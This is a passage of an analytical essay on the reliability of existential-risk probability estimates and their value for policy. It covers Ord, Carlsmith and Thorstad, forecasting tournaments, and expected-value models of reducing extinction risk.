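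Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance it would produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate was lower, at below 1 in a trillion per year. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence, even if the collider is perfectly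 safe.

The formula poses a problem for Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 4.5 million for power-seeking AI. If he was 90% sure of the reasoning behind it and would accept Carlsmith's original 5% without that reasoning, his overall estimate should have been about 1 in 200. If he would fall back on 1 in 1,000 instead, it should have been about 1 in 10,000. He had a dozen arguments for doubting the biological risk, and several independent arguments are less likely to all be wrong than a single one. But many of his arguments draw on the same historical record, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

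Ord can't get to 1 in 30 this way, though. A 10% chance of a flaw leads to 1 in 30 only if the flawed cases carry a 1 in 3 chance of catastrophe, as the last row of the table shows. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use there, so the inscrutable part of the estimate remains, in a different term of the formula. Allowing for errors can also lower high estimates. If there is an even chance that the case for a 1 in 10 risk from AI is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the total falls to about 1 in 20. The model-error argument is strong against anyone who claims to know that a risk is one in a billion, but it does little to help decide between 1 in 30 and 1 in 3,000.

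Someone might object that this argument proves too much, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply is sensible, but it makes mechanisms important again, because a danger with no mechanism gives no reason to prefer one action to another. For AI or engineered viruses, people can at least say which actions seem to make things worse.

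### People have predicted the end before

Thorstad credits the philosopher Petra Kosonen with a more general reason for doubt: people have often predicted doom and have always been wrong. In Ryan Briggs's version of this argument, the failure of hundreds of earlier predictions is a reason to doubt a new one. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* sets out his argument and disputes it.

One answer is that today's arguments are better than the old ones, many of which were about gods. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common social pattern behind the many technological apocalypses people have expected, but treats the plausibility of each one as a separate question. That seems right, because a pattern of false alarms can explain why an unfounded fear spreads, but some fears that spread in the same way could still be justified.

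Past predictions of extinction are also a poor guide to how reliable such warnings are, because only survivors can look back on them. Suppose a thousand civilizations each hear one warning that they are about to die out, and half the warnings are correct. Five hundred civilizations disappear, and historians in each of the others find that their only warning was false. They would find the same thing if every warning had been false, so their records don't show how many were correct. *Memetic Judo #1* makes the same point, arguing that because a prediction of extinction can come true only once, the fact that none has is weak evidence.

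This doesn't protect every failed prediction. People survive most disasters, even very large ones, and can check whether they happened. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They didn't, and if they had, the survivors would have known. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar test for risk estimates. If a theory of an extreme disaster also implies how often smaller ones should occur, researchers can compare that rate with how often they do occur.

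Nanotechnology, which Pierson mentioned as a possible false alarm, is also a better example than failed predictions of extinction in general. Thorstad recounts that Yudkowsky was once so afraid of self-replicating nanobots that he founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligent AI that could stop them, then came to believe that such an AI would kill everyone. Nobody built the nanobots. The survival of observers can't explain that, because people could have built them, suffered some damage and lived to describe it. This counts against Yudkowsky's judgment about future technology, but much less against Ord or Carlsmith, who made their estimates separately and when AI was already advancing quickly.

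Most published estimates also imply that the world will probably not end. Someone who gives a danger a 1 in 30 chance expects it not to happen. If 20 independent warnings each gave a 1 in 30 chance, and all were accurate, there would still be about an even chance that nothing happened. After 100 such warnings the chance would be about 3%, and a clean record would begin to suggest that the estimates were too high, setting aside the problem about observers.

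Pierson pointed out that effective altruists had been right to worry about pandemics before COVID-19. Thorstad replied that their actual predictions were about pandemics that end civilization. By that standard, COVID-19 neither confirms nor refutes their estimates, since a 1 in 30 risk of such a pandemic over a century is compatible with many smaller outbreaks.

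## Are personal probabilities a sound way to state these risks?

Personal probabilities are a clear way to state what someone believes about existential risk, but they are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Ord meant his figures to convey only the right order of magnitude, and Carlsmith published his to help people find out where they disagree. The figures become a problem when other people use them to decide what to fund or ban.

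### Why give a number at all?

People have to make decisions about risks whether or not they state a probability. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* describes a traveler who can buy insurance for $10 and thinks there is a 1% chance of using it to get a $500 refund. The insurance is worth $5 in expectation, so the traveler shouldn't buy it. Someone who buys it without any special dislike of risk is acting as if the chance were at least 2%.

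The same reasoning works for extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 billion program would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from engineered pandemics, and that a government will pay up to $1 million to save a life. With eight billion people alive, the program is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 80,000. Someone who believes Ord's 1 in 30 and someone who believes 1 in 3,000 should both approve it. Their disagreement matters only when the program competes with others for the same money. Even if no official states a probability, a government that thinks the program would work but rejects it is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 80,000.

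The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that people who refuse to quantify something often end up counting it as zero. His main example in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (2024) is a charity for farmed shrimp. People object that nobody can precisely compare the suffering of shrimp with that of humans, and then they leave the shrimp out. He thinks people dismiss longtermist causes in the same way, and that even a very rough estimate would be less wrong than an unstated zero.

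Refusing to give a number often amounts to treating the risk as zero, but it doesn't have to. Many people buy smoke alarms without being able to say how likely a fire is. Anthony DiGiovanni, a commenter on Chappell's post, described another option, suspending judgment about the total consequences and deciding on other grounds, such as moral views that don't depend on them. Another commenter, titotal, had often found "quantified" analyses to be gut feelings with a number attached. Michael Dickens answered that a gut feeling with a number is at least easier to criticize. The disputes over Ord's list support Dickens, since Thorstad could hardly have shown that "a serious risk" was too high by a factor of 100. Chappell agreed that people shouldn't trust numbers blindly and may discount those based on weak evidence.

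In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he made a stronger claim about small probabilities. Suppose a model with 99% credence implies that a project will save ten lives, and a model with 1% credence implies that it will save a million. The expected number of lives saved is about 10,010, and nearly all of it comes from the model that is probably wrong. So to show that the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that the high-stakes model deserves far less than 1% credence, not just that the stakes are very likely low.

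Chappell allowed one exception, in which an equally credible scenario with the stakes reversed cancels the first. A later commenter, TFD, pointed out that many moderately bad possibilities could add up to the same effect, because an expected value is a sum over everything that might happen. Chappell accepted that other high stakes could outweigh the 1% scenario. His arithmetic is correct, but it can't be used to determine whether 1% is the right probability for a particular scenario.

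### The case against using the numbers in policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to guide a private company. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because governments have to justify restrictions to the people they burden. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence.

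Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Asteroids have never caused human extinction either, but scientists can estimate the risk by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how well people will control it. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to trust one person's judgment over another's.

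A good track record doesn't solve this, they argue, because a forecaster can have one and still consistently exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under a common logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which measures squared errors.

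Those numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. A test made up entirely of rare events would be much quicker. If someone gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, and those forecasts were right, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the events happened. If none did, people would have good reason to suspect exaggeration. But such a test would only measure how well someone forecasts rare events in general, and that skill might not carry over to extinction.

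Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect inflated estimates. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess too high than too low. The penalty can't explain Ord's or Carlsmith's figures, though, because nobody was scoring them.

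Numbers can fail as communication too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reserved that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. Her number at least made the difference visible, which is what Carlsmith wanted from numbers. If Khan had only called the risk small, Narayanan and Kapoor might have thought she agreed with them.

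One reader of the essay objected that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and they have no better data for that judgment than their opponents have for theirs. Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much an action would change the risk, rather than the overall probability. A single figure for "the risk from AI" already includes a guess about what people will do. Similarly, if astronomers were certain to spot and deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to look for asteroids.

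Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for unique and rare events are useful and can help with policy. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks, including a negligible one, and Hickman could test a policy against the same range. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is still a good reason not to present 10% as a measured risk.

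### The nontrivial probability gambit

In December 2025, Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* described a way of defending the figures that Thorstad called the "nontrivial probability gambit", which is to answer a criticism by assigning the disputed claim a small but significant probability without new evidence. The claim most in dispute was the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad had argued that this was implausible to begin with and that nobody had offered enough evidence for it. Chappell had answered that even a 1% chance of it would make the expected stakes high.

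Thorstad compares the move to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe. The usual objection is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is the "time of carols", a scenario in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Giving it a 1% probability would make the future look terrible in expectation, but someone else could then name a wonderful scenario to balance it. To stop trading scenarios like this, people have to argue about which ones are more plausible.

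He also says that very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the distant future. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios can't add up to more than 100%, so at most 100 of them can have a 1% chance each. Since people can describe millions of such scenarios, almost all of them must be far less likely than that. He would readily give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

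David Mathers, commenting on the forum's copy of the post, found the comparison unfair. Most people want humanity to survive and probably always will, so they have a reason to reduce existential risk, whereas hardly anyone would work for a future of compulsory carols. A low-risk future could also come about in many more ways than one with compulsory carols. Mathers still thought Thorstad might be right that the time of perils deserves a tiny credence. His argument is the kind Thorstad had asked for, about relative plausibility. It makes the time of perils much more plausible than the carols, but doesn't show that its probability reaches 1%.

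Thorstad's best argument concerns repeated use of the gambit. Each time a defender says "even if there is only a 1% chance that I'm right about this", the expected value drops by a factor of 100. Some philosophers recommend ignoring probabilities below a threshold, so that tiny chances of enormous rewards don't control every decision. Thorstad cites thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton. A case for action falls below even Monton's threshold if it requires eight or more independent claims with a 1% chance each, since the chance that all eight are true is 10⁻¹⁶.

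The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had argued that longtermism doesn't depend on probabilities that small. They wrote that wearing a helmet to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death on a 35-mile bicycle ride isn't fanatical, and suggested that carefully spending a billion dollars has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That figure would have to be multiplied by 1% six more times to fall below Monton's threshold, but only once to fall below Borel's.

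Multiplying by 1% each time is right only if the claims are independent, or if each still has a 1% chance once the earlier ones are true. If the first of the eight has a 1% chance, but each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones are true, the total is about 1 in 13,000, nearly a trillion times higher than 10⁻¹⁶. Some of the claims might well support one another. For instance, a civilization that has learned to manage dangerous technology may also be more likely to grow very large.

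People who reject thresholds can also use the gambit more times than Thorstad suggests. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad criticizes, estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would create 10²⁸ lives in expectation, assuming a 0.01% chance of a future with 10⁵² happy people. Thorstad would object to this assumption first, but someone who grants it could multiply the result by 1% eight times and still be left with 10¹² lives, or a trillion.

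### Who has to argue for what?

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. His post was about how expected value works, and its 1% was an illustration for readers who already found the scenario somewhat credible. He also wrote that people may assign vanishingly small credences when they sincerely think them warranted, which is how he dismisses a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for a small payment. In a 2022 paper, Thorstad had called the time of perils "probably false" and inferred that existential risk might not be overwhelmingly important. Chappell said this doesn't follow, because a claim that is probably false can still be likely enough to matter.

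Chappell is right on that narrow point, since the paper needed the probability to be tiny. Mathers agreed that the paper didn't make this clear, but thought Thorstad had probably worded it loosely rather than misunderstood expected value. Thorstad said that academic readers already know how uncertainty works.

Chappell's larger complaint was that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as the default. Thorstad calls a claim implausible and demands extensive argument from anyone who disagrees. But Chappell finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions implausible, such as his apparent confidence that people won't settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. Chappell calls it "just stacking the deck" to require one side to argue for its view while the other side's priors stand unless refuted.

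It doesn't help to ask which side is using the more extreme numbers. A commenter on Chappell's earlier post, tobycrisford, argued that the charge of overconfidence applies instead to anyone who takes an enormously long future seriously, because they must eventually claim that the risk of extinction in a given century is absurdly small. The commenter later withdrew this, after seeing that the risk only has to fall in inverse proportion to the time already survived. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 11 in century 11, 1 in 12 in century 12 and so on, the chance of getting from the end of century 10 to the end of century 1,000 is 1%, and to the end of century 10,000 it is 0.1%. Lasting ten times as long is always ten times less likely, so the average length of the future has no limit, even without assuming an extraordinarily low risk for any century that people could imagine planning for.

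The burden of proof should depend on what someone wants others to do. A donor who gives away their own money because of a 1% credence owes strangers very little explanation. Someone who wants a government to restrict a technology owes a lot, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. So does a foundation that asks others to move money from proven health programs to work on a speculative danger. Thorstad can say that an estimate lacks support without giving his own. But if he wants readers to conclude that reducing the risk isn't worth much, he has to show that the probability is tiny, and a lack of good arguments for 1% isn't enough to show that.

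The gambit matters less for the risk estimates themselves than for claims about the value of the far future. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI isn't a small probability, and he didn't offer it as a fallback. Someone would be using the gambit if they conceded that the case for 10% is weak and then said that the risk must surely be at least 1%. A 1% risk already means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so the retreat would make very little practical difference, and the 1% would therefore need evidence of its own.

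### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If personal probabilities reflected shared evidence, well-informed people's estimates should move closer together after months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, mostly on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They made forecasts over four stages, discussed them in teams, and could earn money for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say. The last reward substituted for one based on accuracy, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay participants.

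The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. The median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, and the median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. Their medians for extinction, with the experts' figures for each danger coming from specialists in it, were:

| Danger | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts higher by a factor of |
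|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The superforecasters disagreed with Ord about which dangers matter most as well as about the total risk. They thought nuclear war about seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens, whereas Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war. But the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about natural pathogens. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe from these, against the experts' 0.85%.

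The experts weren't a neutral sample, since they were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetups. The institute had trouble recruiting experts, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that specialists who volunteer to spend months debating the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas. That could have raised the experts' figures, but it doesn't mean the superforecasters' figures are right.

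Hardly anyone changed their mind, and on biological risk the two groups moved apart. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It makes more sense if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where no result would ever embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

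Participants also gave simpler explanations, such as anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and replies that arrived after they had forgotten the discussion. So in 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, in which the typical skeptic put in 80 hours. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

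New data did bring forecasters closer together in a later study. The institute asked superforecasters and experts about biological risk, then showed them one another's forecasts and the results of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates converged to a notably narrower range. Seeing one another's forecasts may explain some of that convergence. But the participants in 2022 had also seen one another's forecasts and had not converged, so the trial results probably helped.

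A side experiment casts more doubt on stated probabilities. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. That is like the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for people who already had considered views or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would change estimates by a factor of 1,000, which is more than the gap between Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates for engineered pandemics.

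### Do bad AI forecasts discredit the low risk figures?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The superforecasters did badly on the four about AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

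Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much from green technology, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far don't favor either worried or unworried forecasters. But they count against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts.

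In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored a different set of forecasts, mostly from a panel that the same institute set up later. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but it scored 94% by September.

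"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers another survey, in which the median forecast for the same benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also close on most of the other tests. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

If superforecasters expected AI to advance slowly, their 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was probably too low by their own standards. A rough correction is possible because in the same tournament they also estimated the risk assuming that AI as capable as people arrives by 2070. Their median then more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That would move them about halfway to the experts' 3%, but still leave them far below Ord's 10%. Someone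 who now expects such AI within a few years might give a higher estimate, since there would be less time to prepare than if it arrived in the 2060s.

This correction covers only the speed of progress. A forecaster who misjudged how soon AI would succeed at mathematics might still be right that AI systems won't seek power over people, or that people could stop them. Superforecasters and specialists have also erred in the other direction, by overestimating how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The superforecasters' 0.01% estimate for engineered pathogens depends on AI progress only as far as AI makes such pathogens easier to create or to stop.

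More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that AI has reached general human ability. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%. By then, AI may do much of the forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters already equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary ones.

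## Does a higher risk estimate make prevention more valuable?

A higher estimate makes prevention more valuable if the danger will soon pass, but can make it less valuable if the danger will last. In that case, even if humanity survives this century, it will probably die out in one of the next few, so there is less future to save. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argued that people with high estimates therefore have a weaker case than they think for putting existential risk above everything else. He takes their estimates as given and disputes only the value of reducing the risk, so Ord's 1 in 6 could be correct even if Thorstad's argument succeeds.

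### A model in which the level of risk cancels out

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had presented an earlier version of the argument, based on a model by Ord and Tom Adamczewski. In the model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

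V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The value of the reduction is therefore

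f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of getting five centuries. If it is 1%, the same proportional cut adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of getting 100 centuries. Either cut is worth a tenth of a century, and even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century.

Cutting this century's risk by 10% is still very valuable under the model, because it is worth a tenth of a century of human life. Ten billion people live a trillion years between them in a century, so the reduction is worth 100 billion years of life. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, puts the cost of a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100. At that price, the reduction would be worth up to $10 trillion. But the model does rule out the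 claim that even a minute reduction outweighs everything else. Reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth about one year of life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty could well be better.

These assumptions are too simple, so Thorstad varied them. If later centuries are better than this one, because more people live longer and happier lives, prevention is worth more, but the gain is much larger for people who think the risk is low. The table shows the value of a 10% reduction in this century's risk.

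| Value of the Nth century | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Longer-lasting protection doesn't help the pessimist much either. If the risk were 20% per century, reducing it by 10% in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths of a century. A 90% reduction in every century would be worth 45 centuries, but nobody knows how to achieve that.

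Suppose a reader of Thorstad's other work comes to believe that the risk is 0.2% per century instead of 20%, and expects the value of centuries to grow as in the bottom row. By Thorstad's own model, that reader should now value a 10% reduction about 11,000 times more than before. Thorstad accepts this consequence, and says that many people in these debates may have been arguing for their opponents. Ord noted in the comments on the forum's copy of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that he had made a similar point in *The Precipice*.

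### How long would the danger have to last?

People with high estimates can avoid this result if they expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that any civilization with powerful technology passes through a "time of perils", in which it either limits what people may do or perishes. Ord's figures also imply that the risk will fall, since he gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding existential catastrophe forever. That would be impossible if every century had a risk of 1 in 6.

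Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, q. The safe period is worth S = v(1 − q)/q to anyone who reaches it. A reduction of this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part is the benefit during the time of perils, which never exceeds f × v. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe period. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, and this century's risk is reduced by a tenth, the second part is 2% × 80% × 9,999v, or about 160v. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

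| Risk per century after the perils | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(In one sentence of the paper, Thorstad gives 160v as the value for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his table both give 16v.)

If the perils never end, the value is 0.1v, as in the simple model. The argument that prevention is astronomically important therefore works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend a great deal on improving it. The second is almost certain to die whatever they do about today's risk, and would do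 better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad's title, "High risk, low reward", is accurate only if the time of perils is long. If it lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the higher estimate makes prevention more valuable, since a 10% reduction is worth about 20v when the danger is 2% per century and 160v when it is 20%. If the perils last 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth about 14v at 2% and 3v at 20%. The two estimates give equal values when the perils last a little over 12 centuries. Most people who call this a uniquely dangerous time expect it to be much shorter than that, so their intuition that high risk makes prevention urgent is consistent with their other beliefs, although they still need a reason to expect the risk to fall.

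### Why would the risk fall?

The risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20% to 0.01%. Pessimists usually say that the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more destructive. *High risk, low reward* considers three reasons to expect a fall anyway and finds none strong enough.

People who had settled on other planets might survive a disaster on Earth. Settlement would protect well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad suspects that an AI able to take control of Earth could also deal with a few colonists on Mars, and that people who released a deadly virus here could also get it there. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they are many millennia in the future.

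The political scientist Matthew Rendall replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that only a few settlements would have to survive. Some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else and might cut off all communication, so that neither a hostile AI nor a dangerous ideology could reach them by radio. Attackers would have little reason to travel so far, and defenders would have time to prepare. A commenter answered that a hostile AI could send a probe instead, and that present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. If such an AI had a motive to kill isolated islanders on Earth, it would probably have the same motive to kill colonists. Colonists would also depend on advanced technology to stay alive. Rendall's argument is a good reason to expect some protection in the distant future, but it doesn't establish the fall in risk within a few centuries that the pessimist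 needs.

**Wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that Ord says little about why this should happen or how much it would help. He reasons that if all countries acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's population would care about 20 times as many people. Even if that reduced the risk twentyfold, the risk would fall only from 20% to 1%. In the table's top row, a 10% reduction is then worth at most 1.6v. Patience has similar limits, because voters are unlikely to accept a government much more patient than they are.

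**Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, built an economic model in which consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it:

risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

C is the output of ordinary goods, H is the output of safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They therefore move workers and scientists into safety. Risk may rise for some centuries, but it then falls toward zero if safety is effective enough compared with the harm from consumption.

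Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. His main objection is that the feared AI systems and viruses come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can create dangers too. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them toward it, and Ord thinks developing it might do more harm than good. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather let others pay, and the people with the most to gain haven't been born. These objections weaken the argument considerably, though they don't show that wealth would fail to reduce the risk.

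A fall by a factor of 2,000 may also be less extraordinary than it sounds. In the comments on the forum's copy of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader pointed out that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers safer by larger factors. Another argued that the risk must have been low for most of history, since humanity is still here. Anyone who believes the risk has jumped to 20% has already accepted one surprising change, and a later fall isn't much more surprising than the risk staying high forever. A third reader answered that the risk would stay high for a long time under many simple patterns, such as a steady upward trend or a very slow oscillation. The second reader partly agreed but still thought nobody could justify odds of 100,000 to 1 against a fall without looking at the evidence. That seems right, and the disagreement also shows how little anyone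 can infer from the general shape of history.

**Protection by AI.** A sufficiently powerful AI with good aims might prevent wars, pandemics and the creation of dangerous rivals. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. For many pessimists, it is the main reason to expect a short time of perils. If they fear AI because they think it will soon be able to overpower everyone, the same ability would let a well-behaved AI protect everyone.

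The argument from AI works poorly for someone who worries about many weaker systems, as Carlsmith did, because none of them could keep all the others in check. The protection would also have to last, because in the simple model removing all risk for three centuries adds only three centuries' worth of value. And Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement apply as much to an AI that protects humanity as to one that takes over. But in this paper he shows only that pessimists need a time of perils, not that the version most of them believe in is implausible.

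### Three mistakes, or three assumptions?

In the second paper, Thorstad identified three mistakes in published calculations of what prevention is worth. He also turned the paper into a blog series called "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk".

The first is to consider the total risk over a very long time instead of the risk in each century. Nick Bostrom imagined a billion years in which a billion people at a time live on Earth, or 10¹⁶ lives in all. He calculated that lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad concludes that this reduction, though it sounds tiny, is enormous. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to be below about 2 in a million per century, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' 20%.

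Ord objected in his comments that the action Bostrom was evaluating doesn't have to make the risk this low. There only has to be some chance that the risk falls that far for other reasons. Relatives of the nautilus, a sea creature with a coiled shell, have survived for about 500 million years, so such low risks are possible. Ord suggested that even a 1 in a million chance might be enough, and thought the real chance was much higher. He is right that Bostrom's reduction and the later fall are separate. But 100 million lives multiplied by one in a million is just 100, so a chance that small would be enough only if the future could hold far more people than in Bostrom's cautious example.

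The second mistake is to ignore background risk, which is the risk from all the dangers that an action doesn't reduce. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion program that would reduce the extinction risk from biology by 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last for another 10,000 centuries. If the total risk is 20% per century, a humanity that survives this century can expect to last only five centuries, including this one, so the program's benefits are 2,000 times smaller. With their power law estimate of the biological risk, the cost of saving a year of life rises from $18–$50 to about $35,000–$100,000. At a background risk of 1%, the cost is still $1,800–$5,000, far more than the $100 it costs health charities.

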